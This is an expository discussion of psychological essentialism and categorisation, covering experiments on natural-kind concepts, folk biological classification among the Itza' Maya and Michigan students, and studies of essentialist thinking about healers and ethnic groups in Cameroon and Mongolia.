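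Ahn and colleagues replied that the children in the flowerpot experiment were not told what kind of seed they were hearing about. But the children were told that it came out of an apple, and from that they could easily infer that it was an apple seed. Strevens's explanation would then still work.

Ahn and colleagues also argued that people must distinguish laws about a kind from other causal facts, and that Strevens had not explained how. Dodos were slow and tasty, so hunters killed them all, but nobody thinks that being killed by hunters is part of being a dodo. Ahn and colleagues think people exclude the hunters because they expect an animal's essence to be biological. That seems plausible, but someone could expect the relevant causes to be biological without thinking that there is only one. Rips calls the mere belief that something or other causes lions' properties "unobjectionable but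 toothless". If essentialism claims no more than that, it hardly differs from Strevens's view.

Evidence that people expect a single shared cause would distinguish the two views better. Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew the underlying causes grouped things by shared cause rather than surface features. In another experiment, Lee Brooks and Timothy Wood had people learn categories with overlapping features but no defining one. Afterwards, almost everyone said a single feature must have defined each category. This shows that people expect a category to have a single basis, though a defining feature need not be a hidden cause.

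Ahn, Taylor and colleagues, in *Causal essentialism in kinds* (2013), asked people directly about hidden causes. They invented categories with three features each. One category was "egoogles", animals that eat weeds, smell bad and have no natural predators. Some of the 31 Yale students read that egoogles were a kind of animal. Others read that a high school student had used the name for the animals on even-numbered pages of his Google search results. The students then rated whether there was something that all and only egoogles share and that causes their other features, "whether or not we know what that thing is". Across all the invented categories, the average rating on an eight-point scale was 5.77 for kinds and 3.65 for arbitrary groups.

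The question described an essence placeholder almost exactly, and people mostly agreed that kinds have one. This is better evidence against Strevens's view than the flowerpot example, though such a leading question may have given some people the idea. People also mostly agreed when asked about artifacts, not only living things and disorders. That seems to conflict with Keil's coffee pot example, but artifacts might have a different sort of hidden cause. Paul Bloom has suggested that this cause is the designer's intention, which would explain why a chair has legs, a seat and a back.

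### Tea and swamp water

Most adults can name the supposed essence of water, H2O, but whether they call a liquid water doesn't depend only on how much H2O they think it contains. In *Water is not H2O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt compared people's estimates of the H2O in various liquids with whether people call those liquids water. On average, people estimated that tea is 91% H2O, salt water 83% and swamp water 69%, yet they call swamp water "water" more readily than tea.

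Strevens took this as support for his view that people judge whether something is water directly from how it looks and behaves. Ahn and colleagues object that this view would not favour swamp water over tea either, since both lack the usual colour and smell of water. They suggest instead that "water" has two senses, as "man" can mean either a human being or a male one. In the narrow sense, it means pure water, and H2O is what matters. In the broad sense, it also covers swamp water and carbonated water. Tea contains water in the narrow sense but is not a kind of water, just as a building contains bricks but is not a kind of brick.

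This reply preserves the link between water and H2O, but only for the narrow sense of "water". People use the broad sense when they call swamp water "water", and the reply doesn't explain why that sense includes swamp water but excludes tea. People may also consider where a liquid comes from and what they use it for, neither of which is a hidden essence.

Borderline cases raise a related objection. If an animal either has the tiger essence or lacks it, being a tiger shouldn't come in degrees, but people's acceptance of items as fish or fruit rises gradually with typicality. An essentialist can answer that people are often unsure which things have the essence. Someone who hesitates over whether a tomato is a fruit may still think a botanist could settle it. Hampton's exceptions fit this answer quite well, since people accepted whales as fish less often than their resemblance to fish would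 predict.

Essentialists can also drop the requirement that category membership be all or nothing. Rips treats it as an optional part of the hypothesis, and Ahn and colleagues report considerable disagreement about whether people think essences are necessary and sufficient for membership. Gelman's example is cousins, whom people think of as sharing an essence even though some are more closely related than others. Dropping the requirement is reasonable, but it makes essentialism harder to test, because neither sharp nor fuzzy boundaries would count against it.

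### Two ways to be water

Tobia and colleagues tested Putnam's example on non-philosophers. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed both comprehension checks. Each person read about something from Twin Earth whose underlying makeup differed from that of gold, tigers or water. When it also looked different, most people said it didn't belong to the category (69% for gold, 75% for tigers and 81% for water). When it looked the same, the most common answer was that it belonged in one sense but not in another, considering what it really means to be gold, a tiger or water.

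| Lookalike from Twin Earth | Belongs in one sense but not in another | Belongs | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only about a quarter of the people asked about gold or water gave the philosophers' answer. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for natural kinds, one based on appearance and behaviour and the other on the deeper cause. Having two criteria differs from graded membership. A stool with a low back might be "sort of" a chair, but the Twin Earth liquid completely meets the first criterion for water and completely fails the second.

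The wording may have encouraged this answer by prompting people to consider what being water "really means". When other participants rated the two halves separately, they agreed with both only mildly, averaging 4.73 and 4.39 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. These averages could also come from a mix of people who each accept only one half. The forced choice is stronger evidence that individuals accept both halves, because each person who picked the two-sense answer endorsed them together.

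The setting also affected people's answers. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water under a town rule about home pools than under a university rule about supplying water for science tests. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon that looked and tasted like ordinary salmon. People agreed more readily that the fish were salmon in a story about a farmers' market than in one about a laboratory. The 193 graduate students who took part, mainly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, answered much like people recruited online, so a lack of education probably doesn't explain the results.

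These results count against the claim that hidden nature alone decides what people call water or salmon. They also count against the claim that appearance alone does, because many people thought the lookalike was in some sense not the real thing. But even together, the two criteria don't explain why people call swamp water "water" but not tea. Swamp water looks no more like clean water than tea does, and people think it contains less H2O than tea.

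### One concept or several

People seem to have more than one sort of knowledge about the same category. They may have a prototype of a tiger, memories of particular tigers, and a theory that something inside tigers causes their stripes. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that these are different kinds of thing, and that psychologists should stop calling them all "concepts".

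According to the review *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010), Machery defines a concept of dogs as the knowledge about dogs that someone keeps in long-term memory and uses by default to make judgments about them. Prototypes, exemplars and theories all fit this definition. But Machery thinks they are a loose grouping, like round green things, so a discovery about prototypes need not be true of exemplars or theories. If he is right, psychologists who argue over whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories have been looking for a single theory of several different things.

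The review replies that Machery multiplies concepts more than he eliminates them, since he accepts that all three exist. Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, draws the milder conclusion that there are several kinds of concept and that this gives psychologists no reason to drop the word. Malt, however, thought they should drop it. In the online discussion *Some Comments on Doing Without Concepts* (2009), Machery cites her agreement but says her reasons were very different from his.

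In *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, Hampton objects that the mind closely integrates prototypes, exemplars and theories. The Twin Earth answers give this some support. More than half of the people asked about the lookalike water chose an answer that combined appearance and hidden nature, which they could hardly have done without treating both as knowledge about water. "Concept" is a useful word for whatever connects these two kinds of knowledge.

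## Plants and animals in different cultures

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were Americans, and many were university students. Medin and Atran report in *The Native Mind* that findings from such groups, including some about typicality, often don't hold elsewhere. Plants and animals are useful for testing this because people everywhere classify them, often without any schooling in biology. Ethnobiologists, who study how communities name, classify and use living things, have to work out categories that nobody has defined for them.

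### Recovering a classification

The simplest way to learn how people classify plants is to ask them what they call a plant, and then what it is a kind of. Someone who says that a white oak is an oak and an oak is a tree has described three levels of a classification. But a plant's name doesn't always show what kind of plant it is. In *Categories, Classification and Cognitive Anthropology*, the anthropologist Roy Ellen reports that the Nuaulu of eastern Indonesia call a type of shrub *sinsinte*, but that *kasipi sinsinte* is a variety of manioc, a root crop. People also have categories without names. English speakers may group rats and mice together, for example, but they have no everyday word for just those two.

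Sorting tasks can reveal unnamed groups. *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998) describes one in which each person received cards naming local mammals and put together the ones that "go together by nature". The person then merged the piles until no further grouping seemed right, returned to the first piles, and split those into smaller ones. Animals that stayed together in the smallest piles counted as close, and those that shared only the largest piles counted as distant. The researchers averaged these distances across people only if they were similar enough to suggest one shared classification.

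A third method uses category-based induction. A researcher tells participants that all black vultures can catch a disease called eta, and asks whether all other birds can catch it too. The participants have never heard of eta, so they have to answer from their beliefs about which animals are alike inside.

### Ranks

In the 1970s, the anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues concluded that folk classifications everywhere have the same few levels, or ranks.

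| Rank | Animals | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | animal | plant |
| Life form | bird, fish, mammal | tree, bush |
| Generic species | robin, shark, dog | oak, clover |
| Folk specific | poodle | white oak |
| Folk varietal | toy poodle | swamp white oak |

Man-made objects also form hierarchies, since a chair is furniture and a car is a vehicle. But you learn nothing more about chairs or cars from knowing that they are at similar levels. According to Atran, the ranks of living things are more informative. Members of a generic species, whether pigs or termites, can usually breed with one another but not with members of any other generic species.

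People in different cultures put different plants and animals in each rank, though the ranks themselves may be the same everywhere. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala class bats as birds, while the Rofaifo of New Guinea put the cassowary, a large flightless bird, with the mammals. Distinctions at the lowest ranks often depend on local customs. The Itza' distinguish red mahogany from white, though the red kind is no redder than the white. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain, and Maya tradition associates red with the east wind that brings rain. European colonists called maize "Indian corn", as if it were a kind of wheat, and the Maya called wheat "Castilian maize".

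Berlin and Atran both think the generic species, which Berlin calls the folk generic, is the most important rank. It contains the most categories, and people in small-scale societies find these the easiest to recognise and learn. Berlin wrote that they "stand out as beacons on the landscape of biological reality". They also match biological species fairly well. Of the 42 basic Itza' names for mammals, 36 correspond to a single species, as do 30 of 40 names from Michigan. Most of those species are the only local members of their genus, so people there have little reason to distinguish a genus from a species. Atran's term "generic species" reflects this.

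### Oaks and trees

Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues tested Berlin's idea on Californian students in 1976. They looked for the "basic level", at which a category is much more informative than the one above it and not much less informative than the one below. For furniture, this was the level of tables. Students listed an average of 3 features common to all furniture, 9 for categories such as tables, and 10.3 for narrower ones such as kitchen tables. But for living things, the basic level was "tree" and "fish", one rank higher than Berlin's oaks and trout. American students don't seem to know much about oaks. On a nature walk in another study, students called 75% of the species they saw simply "tree".

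In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) therefore expected Americans to make their strongest inferences about trees and fish too, and the Itza' to make theirs about narrower groups. The Itza' live, farm and hunt in the Petén rainforest, which they also tend, and they know its plants and animals extremely well. In the version that Atran describes, 12 Itza' and 21 people from Michigan answered more than 50 questions about whether a property of one group of plants or animals extended to a broader group. The Itza' questions concerned diseases, while the Michigan questions also mentioned unfamiliar proteins and enzymes.

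Both groups favoured the generic species, such as oak, when making inferences. They were about as willing to extend a property from white oaks to all oaks as from swamp white oaks to all white oaks, but much less willing to extend it from oaks to all trees. *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) argues that similarity can't explain this agreement. If people made inferences at whatever level looked most distinctive to them, the Americans should have favoured the level of "tree". Like Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, the Americans expected an important difference between kinds of tree that they couldn't see.

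The Americans may have learned this expectation from language. Coley and colleagues point out that "red oak" and "white oak" both contain "oak", whereas "oak" is a separate word. Someone who has never looked closely at an oak can still work out from the names which level matters. People were no more willing to extend a property to all fish from catfish, whose name contains "fish", than from bass, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But they could have learned how names usually work without relying on a shared word in each question. The experiment is good evidence that two very different groups have the same expectation, but much weaker evidence about where it comes from.

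### Mammals in Guatemala and Michigan

In a fuller 1997 comparison by Alejandro López, Atran and others, Itza' Maya and students from rural Michigan each sorted the mammals of their own area. Atran reports that the two classifications agreed substantially with each other and with an evolutionary one. The match was closest at about the level of scientific families, such as the cat family. Across the group's studies of several populations and kinds of plants and animals, correlations with evolutionary classifications averaged about 0.75 for generic species and about 0.5 when higher levels were included.

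Studying biology at school made little difference, since the Michigan classification was no more scientifically accurate than the Itza' one. The two groups also departed from scientific classification in some of the same ways. Both put the cat and dog families together, apparently because each family includes large, fierce predators. Both also put the opossum with skunks and porcupines. The opossum is a marsupial, but neither area has other marsupials to compare it with.

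Only the Itza' grouped animals by where they live. They put monkeys, squirrels and the kinkajou (a relative of the raccoon) together as animals of the trees. To check this group, the researchers asked which plants the forest most needs to survive, and then which animals have most to do with each plant. The same animals clustered together, although nobody had asked how they were related to one another, so the group is unlikely to be an accident of how people sorted the cards.

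The inferences mostly followed the classifications. Both groups thought goats were more likely to share a new property with sheep than with cows. Americans expected foxes to resemble dogs, but the Itza' expected them to resemble cats. The Itza' recognised that a fox has a dog's snout and paws, but gave more weight to its size and how it hunts.

Both groups also generalised more readily from typical animals, but they disagreed about which animals were typical. Michigan students thought a property of squirrels was more likely to extend to all mammals than a property of bobcats. The Itza' thought a property of jaguars was more likely to extend than a property of squirrels. Jaguars are close to many other mammals in the Itza' classification, but the Itza' also consider them the "truest" animals and say that there is no true forest where nobody hears a jaguar. So for the Itza', typicality depends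 partly on an ideal, which Rosch and Mervis's count of shared attributes would not measure.

### When a varied sample seems weaker

The clearest disagreement concerned pairs of animals. Suppose wolves and deer have one disease, while wolves and coyotes have another. Which disease are all the other mammals more likely to have? A model that Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed in 1990 favours the more varied pair, because it represents mammals better. The model finds how similar each member of the category is to whichever of the two animals it most resembles, then averages the results:

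$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} \max_{p}\, s(p,m).$$

Here $m$ runs over the $N$ members of the category, $p$ over the animals known to have the disease, and $s(p,m)$ is their similarity. In a simple example, the only mammals are wolves, coyotes, deer and moose. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself. Wolves and coyotes have a similarity of 0.8, as do deer and moose, and all other pairs have 0.2. Coverage is then $(1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6$ if wolves and coyotes are known to have the disease, and $(1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9$ if wolves and deer are.

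Michigan students nearly always chose the more varied pair, but the Itza' usually chose the less varied one. Coley and colleagues compared their answers with those of Chicago-area tree experts, who answered similar questions about tree diseases.

| Group | Questions about | Chose the more varied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | Mammals | 96% |
| Itza' Maya | Mammals | 35% |
| Tree taxonomists | Trees | 86% |
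| Landscapers | Trees | 71% |
| Park maintenance workers | Trees | 27% |

The Itza' understood why a varied sample can be useful. When buying several bags of corn, they preferred inspecting one cob from each of two bags to inspecting two cobs from the same bag. They answered the disease questions differently because they thought about how animals catch diseases. One woman considered two diseases, one affecting rats and mice and the other affecting tapirs and squirrels. She reasoned that rats and mice live close enough to infect each other, but tapirs and squirrels probably needed a bat to bite them both, so the second disease seemed less likely to spread.

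The maintenance workers reasoned in much the same way. Most expected a disease of two kinds of birch to affect more kinds of trees than a disease of pines and willows. Many said that birches are easily infected and widely planted.

Including the tree experts was useful because comparing the Itza' with students alone could not have separated culture from knowledge of nature. The maintenance workers also preferred the less varied pair, so this preference isn't peculiar to the Maya. But the taxonomists, who also knew a lot about trees, mostly chose the varied pair, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference either. Education might, since the maintenance workers generally had less of it. Asking about diseases also favoured ecological answers. Asking about an enzyme would have been a better test, because enzymes don't spread from one animal to another.

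The same research group later compared how American bird experts, American undergraduates and ordinary Itza' Maya sorted birds from North and Central America. Using birds from both regions makes it easier to tell whether a difference comes from the people or from the birds. All three groups sorted the birds in broadly similar ways, with some systematic differences. In this line of research, people who know a domain well have tended to use ecological and causal relations as well as taxonomic ones.

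### Is folk biology universal?

Medin and Waxman describe two possible explanations for the agreement across cultures. Berlin's is that people notice distinct groups of plants and animals that exist in nature, while Atran's is that human minds are built to classify living things in a particular way. Atran, Medin and Ross (2004) argue that people in every society think about plants and animals differently from how they think about stones, tools or other people. In Atran's fuller account, natural selection led people to expect that every plant or animal belongs to exactly one generic species, that each generic species has its own hidden essence, and that these species form larger groups.

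Ellen accepts that people classify living things into increasingly broad groups, that they use these groups to make inferences, and that some natural groups are obvious almost everywhere. But he doubts that people have one fixed taxonomy in mind. In his long-term fieldwork, he found that the Nuaulu related categories to one another differently depending on the situation. Palms are also hard to place in comparisons between cultures, sometimes appearing as a life form of their own and sometimes at a lower rank. Ellen thinks that researchers trained in Western science tend to find a taxonomy because they are looking for one, and treat whatever doesn't fit as an exception.

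A serious objection to the sorting studies is that they would have produced a hierarchy of some sort even if people normally thought about animals in several overlapping ways. The researchers asked people to combine piles into larger piles, then used a statistical method that always produces a tree. But the method doesn't explain why different people's trees agreed or resembled the evolutionary classification. It also doesn't explain the sharp drop in the induction experiment between generic species and life forms, though the researchers had chosen in advance which ranks to ask about.

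Atran moved some way towards Ellen's view. In 1998 he still considered the ranks universal, but no longer thought that they determined people's inferences as strongly as he had argued in 1990. The disease questions support this more modest claim, because an Itza' hunter can know that a bat and a tapir are very different animals and still give more weight to whether one bites the other when judging whether they share a disease.

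The evidence for universal belief in essences is weaker than the evidence for generic species. People in both groups expected members of a generic species to share internal properties, but they could expect this because they believe in the causal laws Strevens describes, without believing in a single hidden essence. For animals, the researchers asked the Itza' about diseases of the heart, blood and liver because the Itza' consider those parts essential to life. A comparison with less essential properties, such as weight, would have been more revealing.

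### Names and similarity

Malt, Gennari and colleagues argue in *Where are the Concepts?* that people's concepts often don't match the words of their language, because languages divide the same things differently while their speakers see much the same similarities. Recording names would then not be enough to find people's concepts. English speakers distinguish bottles from jars, for example, and not every language draws the line there, but speakers of different languages largely agreed about how similar various household containers were. In a comparison of 17 languages, people likewise sorted colours more similarly than they named them. Language may still have some effect, since in two of several tasks Mandarin speakers' judgments about objects were slightly influenced by classifiers, words that Mandarin uses when counting things.

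Malt and colleagues still think words can be useful evidence. Their study of words for human movement, such as walking and running, found common patterns across four languages that didn't match the vocabulary of any one of them. Comparing many languages may therefore reveal concepts that a single language obscures. But none of this evidence concerns plants or animals, whose groups are often more clearly separated than bottles and jars are.

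The distinction still matters for the mammal studies, because the cards had names on them. Atran's team chose names over pictures so that people would draw on what they knew about the animals instead of on details of a drawing. That was reasonable, but the sorting can't show how people would have grouped the animals without the names.

People can also call an animal one kind while seeing that it looks like another. The Itza' call bats birds but readily agree that they look like small rodents, a resemblance they regard as superficial. Michigan students, who learn at school that bats are mammals, place them next to rats, although bats are no more closely related to rats than to cats.

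## Social categories treated as natural kinds

In many places, people assume that members of some social categories share a hidden property. They may think that a healer differs inwardly from everyone else, or that a foreigner's baby will grow up to be a foreigner no matter who raises it. They reason about these categories much as Keil's older children reasoned about a horse that a doctor had made to look like a zebra. People don't reason this way about plumbers, and they consider a plumber who retrains as a baker to be a baker. The assumption of a hidden property has some basis for animals, because horses have horse parents and horse organs, but healers and foreigners have the same organs as anyone else.

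### Healers with something inside

Boyer developed his account of such categories from fieldwork among the Fang of Cameroon. His book *Tradition as Truth and Communication* (1990) argues that people who consult a diviner want a true diagnosis. Someone whose child is ill, for example, wants to know what is causing the illness. Boyer argues that anthropologists tend to miss this when they call a diviner's statements "symbolic" or "meaningful".

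The clients also think that only certain people can tell them. In one chapter of the book, *Customised persons*, Boyer argues that listeners judge a statement by its source. They assume that a real shaman is a different kind of person, whom the spirits can affect directly, so his words indicate what the spirits are doing in roughly the way a thermometer indicates a fever. The chapter also considers two other explanations. People might believe whatever the powerful tell them, but that doesn't explain why they take a person's position as a sign of truth. Or they might think that shamans know more about spirits than other people do, as doctors know more about livers. Boyer considers this the only reasonable explanation if listeners judge a statement by its content.

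The Fang explain this sort of difference by *evur*, an extra organ that some people are supposed to have in their bellies. Someone with evur may become a healer, a gifted speaker, a rich man, or a witch who harms people at night. Nobody can see who has it. An anthropologist can explain a word like "potlatch" to outsiders by describing the institution it names. *How to think with 'empty' notions*, another chapter of the book, points out that some fundamental local categories are much harder to explain. Evur is one of these. Fang people disagree about what it looks like and how it works, and what they know about it comes mostly from stories about particular people.

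They learn who counts as a healer in much the same way. A child sees a few healers at work, hears about others, and picks up the word without anyone listing conditions. She comes to assume that healers share something, called evur, that explains what they can do. A man whose patients recover probably has it, while one who performs the same rites but whose patients keep dying may be a fraud. The rites and recoveries are evidence that a man is a real healer, but they don't make him one, just as a yellow shine is evidence of gold, though pyrite has it too. By contrast, someone the government has properly appointed as a judge is a judge even if she is lazy and knows no law, because the appointment makes her one.

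Boyer called such categories pseudo-natural kinds in a 1993 chapter. According to other writers, the chapter argues that people extend to positions like "healer" an assumption they already make about animals. Boyer calls this assumption an essentialist principle in *Religious Ontologies and the Bounds of Sense*, and it is much the same as the belief in a hidden essence that Medin and Ortony described. For healers, then, evur would be the essence placeholder. People can name this hidden property and say where it is in the body, but they still have little idea what it is.

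The comparison with species is imperfect, however. A tiger's essence is supposed to make it a tiger and nothing else, whereas healers, witches and rich men all have evur, so it can't be what distinguishes a healer from a witch. Evur seems more like a talent. English speakers may say that someone was born with an ear for music, and may think a person without one can never be a real musician, but few would call musicians a natural kind. The Fang material also comes from fieldwork rather than experiments. A direct test would be to describe a man who performs every rite correctly and whose patients always recover, and ask people whether he could still turn out not to be a healer.

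### Knowledge that people can't put into words

People asked what makes someone a real healer will probably give an answer, but they may have composed it on the spot. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch argued in *Language, Anthropology and Cognitive Science* (1991) that people don't hold most of their cultural knowledge in sentences. He had worked among the Zafimaniry of Madagascar, who farm by clearing and burning patches of forest. A Zafimaniry farmer can glance at a patch and tell within seconds whether it would make a good field. That depends on the vegetation, slope, soil, water and much else, and Bloch thought nobody could work through so many considerations that quickly in words. He compared this to driving, where a learner follows spoken instructions but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it in words.

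Bloch concluded that anthropologists should be suspicious when an informant explains a custom in neat general statements, because putting the knowledge into words may change it. His argument fits Boyer's account. A Fang villager could use the idea of an inner difference all his life without stating it, and his conflicting remarks about evur needn't mean that his judgments about healers are equally confused.

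But if what people say is a poor guide to what they assume, an anthropologist could attribute almost any assumption to them. Bloch's farmers also provide evidence through the fields they choose, which turn out well or badly. To study assumptions about a category of people, researchers need another kind of evidence. They can, for example, describe a case in which someone's outward signs conflict with their supposed inner nature, and see what people infer.

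### A Mongol baby among Kazakhs

In *Are Ethnic Groups Biological “Species” to the Human Brain?*, Gil-White (2001) studied how people think about ethnicity in a district of western Mongolia, where he lived among the Torguuds, a small Mongol group of herders. Kazakhs make up perhaps 30% of the people there. He chose the district because people there would have little reason to confuse ethnicity with race, class or occupation. The two groups overlap a good deal in physical appearance, neither ranks above the other, and they herd the same animals in much the same way. Both of their religions, Tibetan Buddhism and Islam, accept converts.

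In 1997, Gil-White asked 59 Torguuds to name a child's ethnicity in three cases. In the first, the child has a Kazakh father and a Mongol mother. In the second, that child grows up speaking Mongolian and following Mongol customs, and the only Kazakh he has ever seen is his father. In the third, a Kazakh couple give away a baby less than a year old to Mongols. The boy learns Mongol customs, never meets a Kazakh, and never finds out that he was adopted.

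Most people consistently judged ethnicity by descent. They gave the child of the mixed marriage his father's ethnicity, even when he had grown up entirely among Mongols. Most also said the adopted boy was a Kazakh, although he looked, spoke and behaved like a Mongol and thought he was one. Nobody said it would depend on how the child grew up. A few called the child of the mixed marriage *erliiz*, or half-breed, but explained that they meant a Mongol of mixed ancestry, not someone who belonged partly to each group.

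Gil-White had put the questions in an order that made it seem he wanted people to answer by upbringing. In 1998 he asked another 41 Torguuds the questions in random order, this time about a Mongol girl adopted by Kazakhs. Even more of them answered the adoption question by descent.

These answers don't yet show that anyone believes in an essence. Gil-White translated the Mongolian word *ündesten* as "ethnic group", but it comes from the word for "root". People may have thought he was asking which group the child descended from. "Kazakh" would then be the right answer even for someone who thinks descent has no effect on anything else. In that case, the category "Mongol" would come close to having a definition, namely descent from a Mongol father. Gil-White says that natural kinds seem to be classical categories, in which having the essence is both necessary and sufficient for membership.

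So he asked some of the people who had based their answers on descent in 1998 whether the adopted girl would become exactly like the Kazakhs or would be somewhat different. Almost all said that she would look like a Mongol, even though Mongols and Kazakhs overlap in appearance. Of 23 people, 17 also said that she would behave somewhat like a Mongol, although she had never met one and had learned only Kazakh customs. This expectation goes beyond a rule about ancestry and resembles children's expectation that a calf raised among pigs will moo. But the proportion would probably be lower among Torguuds in general, since all 23 had already answered by descent. It is also easy to agree that someone would be "somewhat different".

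They might also have been thinking of the girl's own parents, since people everywhere notice that children take after their parents. To check this, Gil-White told 14 people a version in which both families were Torguuds but belonged to different clans, the Bangyakhan and the Beelinkhen. People found the question hard to follow and kept saying the girl would have her natural parents' face and character, so he had to explain that he was asking about the clans. Once they understood, they all said she would be exactly like the Beelinkhen who had raised her. One man, Batsükh, had said that a Mongol girl among Kazakhs would keep a Mongol character, and that a Bangyakhan girl would keep her parents' character. When Gil-White asked whether he meant two different things, he said he did.

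The clan version is the cleverest part of the study, because clan membership also comes by descent. But people could name few differences between the clans. They believed the clans had slightly different customs, but could only point to speech and perhaps some wedding songs. If Bangyakhans behave much like other clans, the girl has little distinctive behavior to inherit. A fairer comparison would use clans that have obviously different customs and don't object to marrying each other.

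### What Tsoloo thought about curses

Tsoloo, Gil-White's 21-year-old Torguud guide, disagreed with most of his neighbours. He had heard the questions at least a dozen times and always insisted that the adopted child belonged to the group that raised it and would be exactly like them. He was also afraid of the Uryankhai, another local group, because he thought they could all cast curses. When Gil-White asked whether an outsider who learned all the Uryankhai customs could cast curses too, Tsoloo said no, because you have to be born to an Uryankhai. He said an Uryankhai child adopted by Torguuds would be able to cast curses, but "he wouldn't know it".

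Bloch described this sort of gap between what people know and what they say. Tsoloo had a theory of ethnicity and could defend it, but he didn't use it to think about curses. When Gil-White pointed out the contradiction, Tsoloo accepted it with embarrassment and later changed his views on curses to fit his theory.

Something similar happened with the Kazakhs. Most of those Gil-White asked said that the adopted girl would be a Kazakh, as long as they understood that she would also become a Muslim. At a party, a group of old men gave this answer in chorus. Several young men then angrily told Gil-White that the old men were wrong and that the girl would never be a real Kazakh because she was different inside, and one of them pointed to his chest. Later, Gil-White's young host said that she would be a real Kazakh, exactly like other Kazakhs, but that "inside she is a Mongol".

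Gil-White concludes that his questionnaire underestimates how many people think of ethnic groups as having essences. He may be right, but two scholars who commented on the article explained the quarrel at the party differently. Ma Rong, a sociologist in Beijing, suggested that the old men had grown up with the communist idea that class matters more than ethnicity, and the young men with a new nationalism. Rita Astuti, an anthropologist who works in Madagascar, thought that people might start out believing that they are born what they are, and give this up as they get older. The host's answer is more persuasive than the quarrel because he gave both answers himself. But Gil-White had just told him about the young men's view and asked whether the girl would be a "real" Kazakh.

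### Do people think ethnic groups are species?

Gil-White thinks that humans evolved a way of reasoning about animal species, and that ethnic groups trigger it because they resemble species. This is much bolder than the claim that some Torguuds believe in ethnic essences.

In his account, people who marry, lend and trade need to coordinate with their partners by following the same rules, though it often hardly matters which ones, as with driving on the left or the right. Neighbouring groups therefore settle on different rules, and dealings between them go wrong more often. Arranging a child's marriage to someone with unfamiliar expectations is an especially serious mistake, so parents begin to insist on marriages within the group. After that, almost everyone who has mastered the group's rules has parents who belong to it, so the mastery seems to be inherited. Members also start to dress distinctively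 so that others can tell who they are dealing with.

By this point the group looks much like a species, because its members mate with one another, belong to it by descent, are recognisable by sight, and share many habits that an outsider can't see at once. Gil-White argues that reasoning about the group as a species would also have been useful. Someone who had seen how one stranger handled a debt could predict how the others would, without having to deal with each of them first. So natural selection favoured people who reasoned this way.

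He argues that this way of thinking evolved because groups really did have different rules, but that it is triggered today by a rule of marrying within the group combined with membership by descent. He uses this to explain the persecution of German Jews, who by the 1920s spoke, dressed and largely behaved like other Germans. The Nazis still persuaded many people that even a small fraction of Jewish ancestry carried a corrupt nature, which should have been difficult if people looked for essences only where they saw real differences in behaviour. He explains racial thinking as a similar mistake, in which people take skin colour for something like an ethnic costume.

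The Torguud answers are evidence of what people believe, but only very weak evidence of whether the belief evolved. Astuti points out that adults everywhere could have reached the same belief by thinking about similar experiences. Gil-White replies that an innate tendency becomes more plausible if people hold the belief even where it contradicts their culture's teachings. The conversation about curses is evidence of that kind, but he could not turn it into a test for other people because they disagreed about who can cast curses.

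Several commentators also thought that "species" was the wrong comparison. The political scientist David Laitin noted that everyone accepted the question about a Kazakh father and a Mongol mother, whereas some would surely have objected to one about a giraffe father and an elephant mother. Leaders of ethnic groups work hard to prevent mixed marriages, but no one has to keep giraffes from mating with elephants. The anthropologist Tim Ingold called the argument so absurd that it had to be a spoof. His serious point was that evolutionary psychologists claim that all humans inherit a fixed inner nature, and then claim that this nature includes a belief in such natures.

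Laitin's objection shows that people don't apply everything they believe about species to ethnic groups, but they may still apply some of it. In his own comment, Boyer agreed with Gil-White that descent and marriage within the group lead people to assume an essence, but thought that people also reason about groups in other ways. When people avoid even brief contact with a despised caste, they are treating its members as contaminating, like rotten food, rather than as sharing an essence. When they avenge an attack by striking any member of the attacker's group, they are treating that group as a coalition, as they could a street gang.

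### Hirschfeld's kinds of people

Lawrence Hirschfeld had proposed a rival account in *Race in the Making* (1996). He found that American children expected a child's race to stay the same even if a family of another race adopted the child soon after birth. Gil-White considered his own adoption question very similar. But Hirschfeld argued that these ideas come from a separate set of expectations people have about human beings, not from what children know about animals. In his account, these expectations lead children to look for kinds of people from the start, and their society then teaches them which kinds there are.

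Both accounts fit what most Torguuds said, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how people think about gender. Men don't descend only from men or marry only one another, yet Susan Gelman pointed out in her comment that people clearly think of the sexes as having essences. This fits easily with Hirschfeld's account. Gil-White replies that he never said descent and marriage rules were the only cause of essentialism, just that they make it more likely and stronger. That reconciles his theory with the gender case, but it also means that no category without those features can be evidence against the theory.

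Hirschfeld was surprised to find that three-year-olds treated people in different uniforms, such as a police officer's, as different in kind almost as readily as they did people of different races. By seven, nearly all the children treated race this way, and adults don't think of police officers as a natural kind. Gil-White suggests that young children use distinctive dress as a first clue to which groups have essences, and later learn that police officers don't have to marry one another or have police children. But this is hard to reconcile with his own view that marriage rules lead people to treat a group as a natural kind. If three-year-olds know nothing about marriage rules, those rules can't be why they treat police officers as a kind. Gelman also suspected, more generally, that children think of social groups as having essences before they know who is supposed to marry whom.

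She also listed differences other than marriage rules between the Mongol and Kazakh case and the clan case. The ethnic groups have sharper boundaries, membership that nobody can change, and more differences between them, both visible and supposedly hidden. Any of these could explain why people answered differently. Gil-White replies that most items on the list follow from descent and marriage rules or are themselves part of believing in an essence. He admits that Mongols differ from Kazakhs much more than the clans differ from each other, and with only two comparisons he can't rule out that this explains the different answers.

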